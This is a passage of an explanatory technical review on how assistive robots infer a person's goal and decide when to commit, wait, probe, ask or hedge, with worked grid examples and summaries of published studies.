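The two common ways to extend Wald's test to several hypotheses are both called the multihypothesis sequential probability ratio test. *Randomized Sensor Selection in Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2009) uses the version in which the tester stops when the probability of one hypothesis exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + η). η depends on the acceptable error rate and can differ between hypotheses. An η of 1 ÷ 19 gives a threshold of 0.95.

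*Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations* (2013) uses a different version, in which the leading hypothesis must beat each rival separately by a fixed likelihood ratio. According to the paper, Baum and Veeravalli proposed a similar test in 1994 and named it.

With two goals and equal priors, the two versions are equivalent. With more goals, they can differ widely. Suppose the leading goal is 19 times as likely as each of the others. With three goals, its probability is 0.905. With 30 recipes, it is only 0.40, because the probabilities of the other 29 add up to 0.60. For the robot to be 95% sure of a recipe, that recipe would have to be 551 times as likely as each of the others. A designer who carries over 19 from the two-goal case could build a robot that is usually wrong when it commits.

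Neither version is exactly optimal. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, the multihypothesis test comes very close to the smallest possible average number of observations under every hypothesis, while Wald's two-hypothesis test achieves that minimum exactly.

### Probability, margin, entropy and distance

Robots don't always use the probability of the leading goal to decide whether to commit. Some use the *margin*, the gap between the two most likely goals. Others use the entropy of the whole belief. These measures can disagree, as three invented beliefs show:

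| Belief over three goals | Highest probability | Margin | Share of maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.67 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

A margin rule scores the first and third beliefs the same, although the AI would be wrong 30% of the time with the first and 40% with the third. An entropy rule ranks the first belief above the second, although the second has the more probable leader. If all mistakes are equally bad, the value of committing now depends only on the highest probability, so that is the better measure for deciding whether to commit. Margin and entropy are more useful for showing what the AI doesn't know yet. A small margin means there is a close rival, and high entropy means a question could remove a lot of uncertainty.

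With two goals, the margin is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the more likely goal, so a margin of 0.9 means a probability of 0.95. With ten goals, the most likely goal can have a margin of 0.3 at a probability of only 0.37, if the other nine have 0.07 each.

The simplest rule uses only distance. One common version gives each goal a confidence of 1 − d ÷ D, where d is the person's distance to the goal and D is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. In the grid with D = 10, C has a confidence of 0.6 before the person moves, and A and B have zero. If they go to A, its confidence doesn't pass 0.67 until they are three squares away.

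Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, compared this distance rule with Bayesian methods in 2018, on a robot arm that people steered with a joystick. They used the margin as the measure of confidence. Below a margin of 30% the arm gave no help, and above 90% it gave the most help, taking 70% of the control. Between the two, help was meant to increase in a straight line, which would be

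robot's share of control = 0.7 × (margin − 0.3) ÷ 0.6

The printed formula omits the subtraction of 0.3, so a robot that uses it will take too much control. With only two possible goals, these limits correspond to probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95.

The paper's own method is the switching rule described earlier, with an assumed 10% chance per time step that the person has changed goals. One variant uses only the distance to each goal. The fuller variant also uses the joystick commands, with a Boltzmann likelihood. The fourth method in the comparison is an older one that remembers the path so far and compares it with the optimal path to each goal.

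Jain and Argall recruited 12 people without disabilities who had never operated a robot arm. In the first part, they watched the arm replay 30 recorded movements, each towards one object in a set of two to four. The participants said which object they thought the arm was heading for, or answered "not sure". The four methods made predictions from the same movements.

The distance rule was uncertain until near the end of most movements, and it was both right and confidently wrong for the smallest share of the time. The method with a memory was rarely uncertain, and it was both right and wrong more often. The fuller Bayesian variant did best overall. It was right more of the time than the human observers, who tended to say they weren't sure instead of risking a mistake. Jain and Argall consider such caution good in an assistive robot, because help towards the wrong goal can be worse than no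 help.

In the second part, the participants steered the arm themselves. The distance rule took much longer than the other methods to reach the confidence needed to help (p < 0.001). The method with a memory was the quickest, but it gave high probabilities to wrong goals when people switched targets. In those trials, the fuller Bayesian variant scored significantly better on a measure that penalises confident mistakes (p < 0.01).

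People finished faster with either Bayesian variant than without help (p < 0.001), and faster with the fuller variant than with the simpler one (p < 0.05). But they did all the unassisted trials first, then the simpler variant, then the fuller one, so practice may explain some of both differences. The study is good evidence that a margin rule works better with a good inference method, but it kept the 30% and 90% limits fixed, so it can't show that they were well chosen. It also can't show that the margin is a better measure than the highest probability.

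### Setting the threshold from data

All these rules assume that predictions given a probability of 0.95 are right 95% of the time, which is often false when the model of the person is wrong. One remedy is to choose the threshold based on the results it produces. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) does this for robots that can ask a person for help.

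The robot first discards every intention that scores below a threshold, then works out the best action for each one that remains. If the best action is the same for all of them, the robot takes it, because it doesn't matter which intention is right. Otherwise, it asks the person.

To set the threshold, Lidard and colleagues recorded 500 example situations in which they knew the person's intention. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, each with five settings of the model's temperature, and kept the combinations that passed a statistical test. These combinations are guaranteed, with 99% confidence, to keep the share of failures below a limit that the user chooses. The user can also limit how often the robot asks, though some pairs of limits cannot both be met.

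In a simulated home, a robot had to work out which objects a simulated person was going to collect. The results of five rules were:

| Rule | Tasks that succeeded | Tasks in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated threshold and temperature | 86% | 34% |
| Calibrated threshold only | 86% | 48% |
| Uncalibrated scores | 85% | 48% |
| Entropy below a fixed limit | 75% | 7% |
| Never ask | 73% | 0% |

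To succeed in 85% of tasks, the rule with uncalibrated scores had to keep adding actions to its list until their scores totaled 98%, so the model's scores were far too confident. The table doesn't show whether entropy is a worse measure. The entropy rule had poor results, but it also asked far fewer questions than the other rules, and Lidard and colleagues did not test it at a setting where it asked as often as they did.

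In a second test, a real robot arm sorted household objects according to a person's preferences, using the language models of the time to score the options. To succeed in 85% of tasks, the calibrated robot had to ask at least one question in 95% of them. A robot that never asked succeeded in 62%. Calibration can make a weak predictor safe, but only by leaving most of the deciding to the person. The guarantee also no longer holds if the robot meets people or situations unlike those in the 500 examples.

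### Reversibility, time and the goal at stake

The loss of 12 in the grid applies to an AI that walks all the way to the wrong place before it notices. If the AI stands at (6,8) and takes one step west, it is five steps from A and seven from B, instead of six from each. It has gained a step if A is the right place and lost one if B is, so G and L are both 1 and the threshold for this step is 0.5. An action that the AI can easily undo needs much less evidence than one it can't. The fetcher in the workshop might be justified in walking towards a tool at a probability too low to justify carrying it away.

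Waiting is worth less when time is short. At 0.881, committing at once is worth 3.85, and waiting is worth 4.14 if the AI can keep watching indefinitely. If it can observe only one more step before the chance to help is gone, waiting is worth only 3.48, because a step to the right would leave the goals tied with no more steps to observe. With two more steps, waiting is worth 4.08 and is again the better choice.

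But late help is often also worth less, which raises the threshold. If G falls from 6 to 3 while L stays at 12, the one-shot threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.80, and at a G of 1 it is 0.92. An AI that lowers its threshold as the person nears the goal, without also recalculating the gain, may therefore take a large risk for little benefit.

Some clinical trials also start with a strict threshold and relax it, so that a chance fluctuation in the first results doesn't end the trial. Under an O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a trial can stop at its first interim analysis only if the evidence is very strong, and the requirement loosens at each later one. An AI could do the same where people's first few steps are a poor guide to their goal, for instance because they have to get up and walk round a table first.

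The threshold should also differ between goals. For a mistaken trip to C, L is only 2. With G still at 6, the one-shot threshold for C is 0.25, below C's starting probability of one third. For A and B, the threshold is 0.67. When different mistakes would cause different losses, the AI can multiply each loss by the probability of that mistake and subtract the total from the expected gain.

Many systems ignore such differences. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes a family of robots that predict a person's next action from past behaviour and then do it for them. These methods implicitly treat every action as having equally serious consequences, so the robot would need no more evidence to turn on an oven than to turn on a lamp.

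### Separate thresholds for adopting and dropping a goal

An AI with a single threshold can repeatedly adopt and drop a goal when the goal's probability hovers around that threshold. Suppose the person leaves the tie at (6,8) by taking the steps in the first column below. One AI uses a threshold of 0.9 both to adopt a goal and to drop it. The other adopts a goal at 0.9 but drops it only when its probability falls below 0.6.

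| Step | Belief in A | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0.88 | Waits | Waits |
| West | 0.98 | Commits to A | Commits to A |
| East | 0.88 | Drops A | Keeps A |
| West | 0.98 | Commits to A | Keeps A |
| East | 0.88 | Drops A | Keeps A |
| East | 0.50 | Waits | Drops A |

The first AI changes its plan four times in six steps. This wastes effort, and the person can't tell what the AI will do. The second AI changes its plan twice.

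The threshold for dropping a goal should be lower than the threshold for adopting it, because changing plans carries a penalty. At 0.881, an AI that has not committed should wait, because waiting is worth 4.14 and committing 3.85. If it has already committed to A and stopping carries a penalty of 1, stopping at 0.881 is worth 3.14, which is less than the 3.85 from carrying on, so it should not stop. At a tie, carrying on loses 3 on average and stopping is worth 2.14, so it should stop. The AI should therefore adopt A somewhere between 0.88 and 0.98 and drop it somewhere between 0.5 and 0.88. These ranges are rough, because the calculation treats carrying on as final when the AI could still stop later.

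Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, derive a similar gap for a related decision, whether a person or an automatic controller should be in charge of a machine. Each pays a cost for a takeover. When the person is in control, they should hand over only if automatic control is cheaper from then on by at least both takeover costs combined. When the machine is in control, the person should override it only if human control is cheaper by at least

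person's takeover cost ÷ probability that the override succeeds

Control should therefore stay where it is within a range around the point where the two are equally good. The range is wider for an operator who rarely intervenes, whether from tiredness or too much trust in the machine, because the override probability in the formula is lower. In a simulation of a quadrotor holding its altitude, this policy performed better than leaving either side in control throughout. Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet measured the override probability in real operators.

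Jain and Argall reduced flicker another way, by averaging the joystick input over two seconds. Both methods make the AI slower to respond to a real change of goal. In the earlier example of a person who turns round one step from A, an AI with a switching rate of 0.05 and a single threshold of 0.9 would drop A after one step back. If it instead dropped goals only below 0.6, it would take two steps. The extra step matters little in the grid, but an AI with a lower threshold of 0.1 could keep following a plan the person has clearly abandoned.

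### Limiting the risk of failure

The rules so far weigh gains against losses, so a large enough gain can justify a considerable risk. Where a failure would be serious, a designer may prefer to set a hard limit on its probability. The AI then looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost among those that satisfy

P(failure) ≤ limit

A chance constraint is a limit on the probability of being wrong. Suppose a wrong commitment in the grid carries a penalty of 9, so that comparing expected penalties favours committing when the AI's probability for the goal is 0.881. The chance of being wrong is then 12%, so a limit of 5% would rule out committing. The AI would have to wait until the probability reached 0.982, although waiting gives a slightly worse result on average.

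The limit has to cover the whole task. If an AI makes ten separate commitments and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, it has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake. A single limit also applies equally to all failures, so the designer may need a stricter one for the most harmful kinds.

*Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning* (2019) applies a chance constraint to a self-driving car. The car uses patterns learned from recorded driving to estimate which manoeuvre each nearby driver is making, then chooses a plan that keeps the probability of a near collision below a set limit. Many other planners also account for drivers' intentions, but they don't guarantee that the risk stays below a limit.

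At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Brian Williams and his students have used the same idea for teamwork. In a doctoral thesis that Williams supervised, Levine (2019) describes a robot that keeps a belief about what its human partner intends and continually estimates the risk that the shared plan will fail. The robot adapts to the person only in ways that are safe enough. It asks a question when it is too uncertain, and gives an early warning if failure becomes likely. An extended version saves time by ignoring extremely improbable scenarios, which is reasonable only if the team could still recover from them.

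Yuening Zhang's 2024 thesis, *Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans*, extended this work to what team members believe about each other's plans, which researchers call epistemic planning. One of its two systems, EPike, is a teammate that can see what everyone does, keeps adjusting its plan and speaks up when beliefs differ. The other, TARS, coordinates a team whose members may not see all of each other's actions. It tracks the probabilities of what each member believes and intervenes only when the team's risk of failure exceeds a set threshold.

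MIT AeroAstro's *AI assistant monitors teamwork to promote effective collaboration* gives the example of an AI coordinator that might tell rescue workers searching a building that a colleague has already entered a certain room, or that nobody is covering an area where there may be victims. In a simulated household, a robot controlled by EPike had to fetch the right container for a person's chosen drink. When the robot misunderstood the choice, the coordinator sent it a message with the person's actual intention.

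A risk threshold of this kind can lead to different decisions from a threshold on the probability of a goal. The coordinator may stay silent even when it knows exactly what everyone is trying to do, because they will manage without its help. It may also send a message when it is unsure which of two plans a rescuer is following, because both would leave the same room unsearched. This makes the method well suited to messages, which take little effort to send but distract people when there are many of them.

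Like a list of goals, the coordinator's list of possible beliefs can be incomplete. Someone has to supply it in advance, though the MIT group hopes machine learning will eventually add to it during a task.

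## What to do when two goals are equally likely

When A and B each have a probability of 0.5, the AI's belief doesn't show why they are tied. The person may be walking north and about to turn toward one of them, or they may have a goal but have stopped to take a phone call. They may still be undecided, or they may be happy with either place and waiting for the AI to go first. The best response depends on the reason for the tie, so the AI has to infer that reason from the person's behaviour.

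### Ties that pass and ties that last

The tie on the shared path north will not last. With β = 1, someone going from (6,4) to A has a 50% chance of making a revealing step each time they move. If they walk north all the way to (6,8), the chance rises to 81%. The AI loses almost nothing by waiting while they walk north, since it also has to go north to reach either place.

Other ties can last much longer. The person in the grid has so far been unable to stand still, so suppose now that they can stop at (6,8). As before, meeting the person at the right place is worth 6, going to the wrong place loses 12, and each step of waiting loses 1. A question takes two steps, as in the workshop simulation. The average values are then:

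| The person at (6,8) | Keep waiting | Pick A or B at random | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is about to turn | 3.14 | −3 | 4 |
| Has a goal but has stopped | Loses 1 per step until they move | −3 | 4 |
| Is happy with either and waiting for the AI | Loses 1 per step | 6 | 4 |
| Has not decided | 3.14 minus the steps they take to decide | −3, unless they follow the AI | Depends on whether the question helps them decide |

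A rule based only on entropy, such as BALI's rule for asking questions, would treat all four cases the same.

The value of waiting depends on how often the person makes revealing steps. If each step is revealing with probability q, the first revealing step takes an average of 1 ÷ q steps to appear. An AI that commits after that step gets an average of 3.85 − 1 ÷ q. This is 1.85 if half the steps are revealing. It falls below zero if fewer than about 26% are, and the AI would then do better not to help at all than to keep waiting.

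### Time limits and deadlock

The AI can use how long the person stands still to infer whether they are on their way to one of the goals or are happy with either and waiting. Suppose it starts with an 80% probability that the person is on their way to A or B, and a 20% probability that they are waiting. Someone on their way pauses at each step with probability 0.2 and otherwise takes a step that reveals which goal they chose. Someone who is waiting always stays put, so each pause multiplies the odds that the person is waiting by five.

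| Pauses so far | Probability that the person is waiting | Value of picking at random now | Value of waiting another step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −1.20 | 2.70 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 2.00 | 3.44 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 4.76 | 4.51 |

The AI should therefore wait through two pauses and then pick one of the goals. This two-pause limit depends on the assumed probabilities, so a designer would have to measure how often people pause in the actual task.

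If the AI waits for the person to choose a goal while the person waits for the AI, neither learns anything and the team loses time at every step. A time limit on waiting ends this deadlock, but if both partners use the same limit, they can still choose different goals. For example, if each waits exactly two steps and then picks one of the two goals at random, they will start moving at the same time and go to different places half the time.

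Random timing reduces this risk. Suppose each partner sets off with probability 0.5 at every step, and anyone still waiting follows the one who left. They then go to different places in one case in six, and the deadlock lasts 1.33 steps on average. If each sets off with probability 0.2, they separate in only one case in 18, but the deadlock lasts 2.8 steps on average. A simpler approach is to give the partners different roles, for instance by telling the person in advance that the AI will always let them go first.

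### Picking a goal without more evidence

Picking at random makes sense if the person is likely enough to go along with the choice, which with the values above means a probability greater than one third. If the person already has a goal, a random pick loses 3 on average, which is worse than doing nothing.

When the mistakes differ in size, the AI can pick the goal that loses less if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose A and C are tied at 0.5 while the AI is still at (6,1). A mistaken trip to C loses 2, so going to C is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, while going to A is worth −3. The AI should prefer C until the probability of A passes about 0.69. This rule doesn't help with A and B, where both mistakes lose 12.

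Many programs break ties by a rule that nobody chose. They find the most probable goal with a standard function, such as Python's `max`, which returns the first of several equal values. If the designer listed goal A first, the AI goes to A in every exact tie.

Always choosing the first goal on the list creates a bias that is easy to miss because it may not change the overall accuracy. Suppose 100 people reach a point where goals A and B are equally likely, and half are going to each. An AI that picks at random makes about 25 mistakes with each group. An AI that always picks A because it is listed first also makes 50 mistakes, but all of them affect people going to B. Someone who works at B every day would get the wrong help every time the AI broke this tie. A test in which the true goal always came first on the list would miss the problem and give this AI a perfect score for breaking ties.

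Rounding can have a similar effect, because two goals that should be tied may differ in the last decimal place. It is safer to count goals as tied when the margin between them is small, say below 0.05. A fixed order can still be useful if both partners know it. For example, a team that has agreed to go west when in doubt can't get stuck at (6,8).

### How people choose between equal goals

A person with two equally attractive goals also has to choose between them. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied how people do this with a game on a 15 by 15 grid. Fifty students steered a hungry figure to either of two equally distant restaurants in as few steps as possible, knowing that random drift might push it off course. In the last of ten rounds, as soon as a participant took a step that revealed which restaurant they were heading for, the program deliberately moved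 the figure so that the other restaurant was closer.

Even though the trip was now longer, 70% of participants still went to the restaurant they had first turned towards. A simulated agent that only maximised its expected reward never did this. Across all rounds, the odds that participants stuck to their choice rose by about 22% for each extra step they took before the step that first revealed it.

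In a later experiment with 20 participants, some maps resembled the shared path north. Walls kept the figure equally far from both restaurants until the tenth step. When the program pushed the figure back to where the distances were equal in the final round, 19 of the 20 participants continued to the restaurant they had already chosen. The simulated agent did so in 11 of 20 runs.

Cheng and colleagues also designed crossroads where one path led to a single restaurant and an equally short path kept both within reach. When participants came to the crossroads after four steps, they chose the path to a single restaurant 86% of the time. In an online repetition, they chose it 64% of the time after four steps, which gave them time to think, but only 34% of the time when the crossroads came at the very start and they had just seen the map. A control group, for whom both paths kept both restaurants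 open, showed no such preference in either case. Because people gave up options in this way, a Bayesian observer identified their destination sooner than the simulated agent's.

An AI that watches people can use these results in two ways. First, it should not treat a movement the person didn't choose as evidence of their goal. If someone steps west from (6,8) and a passing trolley forces them back, an AI with β = 1 will again rate A and B as equally likely, but the person is probably still going to A. Second, it should not assume a single switching rate, because people may change their minds freely before they take a step that reveals their goal but tend to keep their choice afterwards. These results come from simple games with little at stake, so the percentages may not hold in a kitchen or a hospital.

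### Choosing beside someone else

People stick to their first choice more often when they believe someone else is present. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated the deliberate push with four groups of 50 people. Of those alone in a room, 56% stuck to their first choice. The share was 86% when someone else was reading a book in the same room, 88% when a second figure on the map was controlled by an AI that participants believed to be a person, and 92% when another participant controlled that figure.

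The two players had separate tasks, and the instructions stated that it didn't matter whether they went to the same place. Participants still went to a different destination from the AI in 70% of rounds. They avoided its destination mainly when the AI revealed its choice before they did or at the same moment. In the 29 rounds where the participant revealed a choice first, the two went to different destinations 55% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. *Spontaneous social coordination through visually grounded theory-of-mind*, a poster by Cheng, Main and colleagues, reports that children aged five to seven also preferred a different goal unless they had revealed theirs first.

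Participants also took longer to reveal a choice when someone else was playing. A Bayesian observer's estimates of their destination were less certain than for people playing alone. This difference lasted from 20% to 47% of the way through the trip when the partner was an AI, and from 13% to 93% when it was a person. The person reading a book caused no such delay. Cheng and colleagues suggest that each player was waiting to see what the other would do. This fits the idea that polite partners delay each other, although every player eventually reached a destination.

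The results suggest that an AI teammate should avoid picking first. If it goes to A to help, an undecided person who doesn't realise it is trying to help may treat A as taken and go to B. If the person in the grid avoided the AI's choice 71% of the time, as participants did when the AI revealed its destination first, a random pick would lose 6.8 on average instead of 3. People who know the AI wants to meet them may well behave differently, and partners who have agreed on a joint goal are a separate case.

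### Critical decision points

The AI can also try to break a tie with a probe, an action meant to make the person's next move more informative. In the grid, it could take one step west from (6,8), which brings it one step closer to A and one step further from B. Because the two goals are equally likely, its average distance to the person's goal stays the same. Someone who wants B might respond by heading east.

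Ghose and colleagues developed a general method of probing for the cooking robot with 30 recipes. It looks for *critical decision points*, which are states where different goals call for different next actions. At such a point, whatever the person does next will say a lot about their goal. To find one, the robot predicts the person's next action under every goal and adds up how much the predictions disagree:

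M(s) = the sum, over all pairs of goals, of D(next actions under one goal, next actions under the other)

Here s is the state and D is any measure of the difference between two probability distributions, such as total variation, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. A state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a threshold that the designer sets.

With β = 1, the total variation between A and B is 0.38 at (6,4), where both goals make a step north likely, and 0.61 at (6,8), where the routes separate. But M for all three goals rises only from 1.76 to 1.84, because C already differs strongly from both A and B at (6,4). The formula weights every pair equally, even pairs that include a goal the person's movements have almost ruled out. A designer who mainly wants to separate A from B should give more weight to pairs of likely goals.

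The robot then plans how to get the person to a critical decision point. It builds a tree of possible futures in which its own actions alternate with the person's, and predicts the person's responses from the goal it currently considers most likely. It scores the end of each branch by

λ₁ × task cost − λ₂ × disagreement

and takes the first action on the branch with the lowest score. After seeing what the person does, it updates its belief and builds a new tree. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the robot cares about progress and information. (The printed formula has a plus sign, which would make the robot avoid informative states, contrary to the aim of the method.)

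For the kitchen, Ghose and colleagues replaced both terms with quantities that suit long sequences of actions. The information term measures how much the imagined actions would change the robot's belief. The task term favours general actions that many recipes share, because these are unlikely to be wasted if the robot has guessed wrong. Ghose and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 10. The tree is four actions deep and follows only the five most likely actions at each point, because a full tree would be too large.

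Suppose the person is making either oatmeal or a parfait. The robot fetches a spoon, which both dishes need. The person then has to fetch either salt, for the oatmeal, or sugar, for the parfait. When they fetch sugar, the robot brings a glass.

### The cooking tests

Ghose and colleagues compared the method with three others. Bayesian Delegation works on whatever recipe currently seems most likely and doesn't try to draw out information. Information gain maximisation chooses actions that change the robot's belief as much as possible, with a reward for fitting the most likely recipe. The third is an earlier version of their own method that ignores past actions. The simulated tasks took 18.7 steps on average when nobody wasted a step. In two trials on a physical robot, one of the researchers played the human cook. The table shows how many extra steps the team needed.

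| Method | Simulation, average | Robot, smoothie | Robot, parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points, with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain maximisation | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points, without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

In simulation, the full method typically made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle. The version without history made mistakes by combining actions that don't appear together in any recipe, such as fetching both a glass and a mixing spoon.

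To see which term was responsible, Ghose and colleagues ran the planner with one term at a time. With only the preference for general actions, the robot guessed the goal well but added unnecessary steps; with only the information term, it added fewer but guessed poorly. The terms' names suggest the opposite. The robot seems to get much of its information about the goal by doing the general work itself, which leaves the person with the steps that distinguish one recipe from another.

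The difference between 0.70 and 7.02 extra steps is large, but the conditions suited the method. The robot's goal predictor was trained on 300,000 valid ways of making the same 30 recipes. The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds. Bayesian Delegation was designed for partners who act at the same time instead of taking turns. Most importantly for ties, neither partner could wait. The tests therefore cover people who have a goal and keep working, and don't show whether the method could end a deadlock or help someone undecided.

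### The hide-and-seek tests

Ghose and colleagues also tried the method on an opponent. A seeker robot had to catch a hider that was following one of several secret routes and took evasive action whenever it saw the seeker. The hider's past movements were often out of sight, so the seeker calculated the critical decision points for the whole map in advance. It scored each possible future by

(λ₁ × distance to the hider + λ₂ × hider's distance to the nearest critical decision point) ÷ probability of the hider's route

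and again chose the lowest score. The division makes futures that depend on an unlikely route less attractive. In practice, the seeker showed itself to drive the hider towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight. The hider went back to its route, and its next move revealed which one it was.

In all four simulated environments, the seeker caught the hider sooner with this method than with two others. One alternative explored at random. The other always tried to get closer to the hider, which made the hider flee so often that its route was hard to recognise. When physical robots were used and a researcher steered the hider, this method took 27 time steps on average. Random exploration took 39 more steps, and direct pursuit took 24 more.

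### Does probing take advantage of the person?

Ghose and colleagues write that the robot's preference for general actions pushes people to take specific ones, but a person who is cooking hasn't agreed to be steered this way. The researchers didn't measure how much effort this takes or how people feel about it. They counted extra steps for the whole team, so the count doesn't show who did the harder ones. For example, a person with limited movement might have been happy to fetch the spoon but wanted the robot to open the jar of tomatoes.

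Any help the robot gives changes what is left for the person to do. Fetching a spoon that every likely recipe needs is useful, and it may bother the person less than a question would. Waiting also has a drawback if the robot eventually guesses wrong and the person has to correct the mistake.

The disagreement over steering a person to a decision point depends largely on whether they already have a goal. Steering mostly changes the order of the work if they do, but otherwise it forces a choice they might have preferred to make later. In the 2023 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who reached a crossroads before they had time to think tended to keep both options open, while people who had chosen a destination tended to stick to it. A robot that hurries someone to a decision point could therefore cause the choice it was supposed to discover, and it would appear just as confident in its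 inference as if the person had wanted that goal all along.

A designer can reduce the problem by making the planner penalize the person's effort. The robot could also probe only with actions that are useful for several goals, and stop probing when the person hesitates. The hide-and-seek tactic of driving someone to a revealing spot is acceptable in a game but would be a poor way to treat a colleague.

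### Asking the person

A question allows more answers than a probe, because the person can say "I don't mind" or "I haven't decided", which they can't express with a step in the grid. At (6,8), if the person is about to turn, waiting is worth 3.14 and a truthful answer is worth 6, so the AI should ask only if the penalty for asking is less than 2.86 steps. If the person has a goal but has stopped for a long time, asking can be worthwhile even with a penalty of almost 6 steps.

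The downside of asking a question depends partly on how people experience it. Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 32 participants in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*. Each participant stocked a grocery shelf and prepared a simulated injection for a critically ill patient, working with a mobile robot that could talk and hand over objects. The robot either checked its understanding before acting or acted without checking, and it either understood requests correctly or misread them in plausible ways. Each participant experienced only one of these four combinations.

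Participants rated how well they and the robot understood each other, and only whether the robot's interpretation was correct had a clear effect on these ratings (p < 0.001). Whether it checked first made no significant difference. Participants also reported more effort when the robot was wrong (p = 0.016) and when it asked for confirmation (p < 0.001), though confirming added slightly less effort in the medical task. The results for confirmation and task severity may be unreliable because their standard errors are all 0.002, which is implausibly small for 32 people using a five-point scale and may mean that the statistical model didn't fit properly.

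In interviews, people in the grocery task whose robot kept confirming things it had understood correctly said they found this tiring, and one wished for a "skip button". In the medical task, many welcomed the same questions, even from a robot that had understood them. People whose robot silently did the wrong thing had to notice the mistake, undo it and explain again. One of them invented their own checks before letting the robot touch the medicine. Another grew resentful and didn't want the robot as a colleague.

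Zhang and colleagues recommend that a robot confirm when it is unsure and a mistake would be serious. If it is unsure but little is at stake, it can act without asking as long as the person can easily interrupt, but it should start asking if it keeps making mistakes. When it is confident, it should usually just act, except in high-stakes tasks, where people still appreciate being asked. The advice about stakes rests mostly on interviews, and six participants said the medical setting hadn't affected them because they knew it was a simulation.

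The study used spoken requests, so it didn't test questions about a goal that the robot had inferred from movement. In a tie, unlike in the study, the AI's estimates show that the goal is uncertain. If it asks "Are you going to A?", it will name the wrong place half the time, and wrong interpretations reduced participants' sense of being understood the most. Asking "A or B?" avoids guessing and takes no longer to answer.

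## Helping before the goal is known

An AI that waits for a goal to pass a threshold gives no help until then. It can often help sooner by taking a *hedged action*, which helps with several of the likely goals at once. The fetcher in the workshop can walk to the toolbox before it knows which tool the worker needs, and the AI in the grid can walk north before it knows whether the person wants A or B.

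The AI can find such actions by choosing the one with the lowest expected cost over its whole belief, instead of picking a goal first. Suppose the person has taken one step north. With β = 1, the AI's belief is then 0.451 for A, 0.451 for B and 0.099 for C. The AI is at (6,1), and the cost is the number of steps it still needs to reach the person's goal.

| AI's move | Steps left to A | Steps left to B | Steps left to C | Expected steps left |
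|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | 12 | 2 | 11.0 |
| Wait | 13 | 13 | 1 | 11.8 |
| West | 12 | 14 | 2 | 11.9 |
| East | 14 | 12 | 2 | 11.9 |
| South | 14 | 14 | 0 | 12.6 |

North is the best move even though no goal has a probability above one half. It stays the best move as long as C's probability is below one half, so the AI could set off before the person does.

Suppose the person walks four steps north and then six west, reaching A on step 10, and the AI moves once after each of their steps. The hedging AI keeps going north until it reaches (6,8) on step 7. By then the person has taken three steps west, so the AI turns west too and reaches A on step 13, as early as if it had known the goal from the start. An AI that stands still until the probability of A passes 0.95 sets off on step 6 and arrives on step 18.

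This works because A and B stop being equally likely before the AI has to choose between them. If the person stops at (6,8) and the AI catches up, no move is left that helps with both goals. A step west or east doesn't change the average distance to A and B, so the AI should wait if there is any penalty for moving. Once A becomes more likely than B, a step west shortens the expected trip by the difference between their probabilities, so the AI should take it when that difference exceeds the penalty.

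### The goal as a hidden state

Researchers describe this kind of choice as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. Here the AI knows the positions but not the person's goal. It observes the person's movements and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief, the probability it assigns to each possible goal. Solving the POMDP gives the best action for every possible belief, accounting for how later movements will change that belief. The AI can therefore correctly compare waiting, probing and asking with its other options.

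The earlier calculation of when to commit was a small problem of this kind, and it was easy to solve because the belief depended on a single number. An exact solution is impractical for a robot arm that can move in any direction at any speed. Fern and Tadepalli showed in 2010 that even when an assistant only suggests actions for a person to accept or reject, finding the best suggestions is PSPACE-complete, so a fast general method is very unlikely to exist.

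A common shortcut is QMDP, which Michael Littman, Anthony Cassandra and Leslie Kaelbling proposed in 1995 and which is also called hindsight optimisation. The AI first works out, for each goal separately, what an action would cost if that were certainly the goal. It then averages these costs using its belief and takes the action with the lowest result:

expected cost of a = Σ b(g) × Q_g(a)

Q_g(a) is the cost of taking action *a* now and then finishing in the best possible way for goal *g*. The table above uses this formula but leaves out the one step that every action takes.

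The shortcut is in the words "best possible way for goal *g*". QMDP assumes the AI can follow a different ideal plan for each goal from the next step on, as if someone were about to reveal the goal. In reality, the AI has to follow one plan until it learns more, so the estimated cost is never higher than the true one. At (6,8), with A and B tied, QMDP estimates that the remaining trip will take six steps. An AI that guessed would need 12 on average, because half the time it would walk to the wrong place and back, so the true minimum is between six and 12.

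This optimism makes the AI wait slightly too long before making commitments it can't undo. In the earlier example of when to commit, the best threshold was about 0.90. Under QMDP the threshold would be 0.944, because QMDP assumes the AI will be certain of the goal after one more step.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, applied QMDP to robot arms that people steer with a joystick. They argue that the approximation suits this task because people keep moving the joystick, so the robot gets information without any effort. The approximation is also fast enough to choose a new movement 50 times a second. They simplify the calculation of each Q_g by assuming that the person lets go of the joystick and the robot finishes alone.

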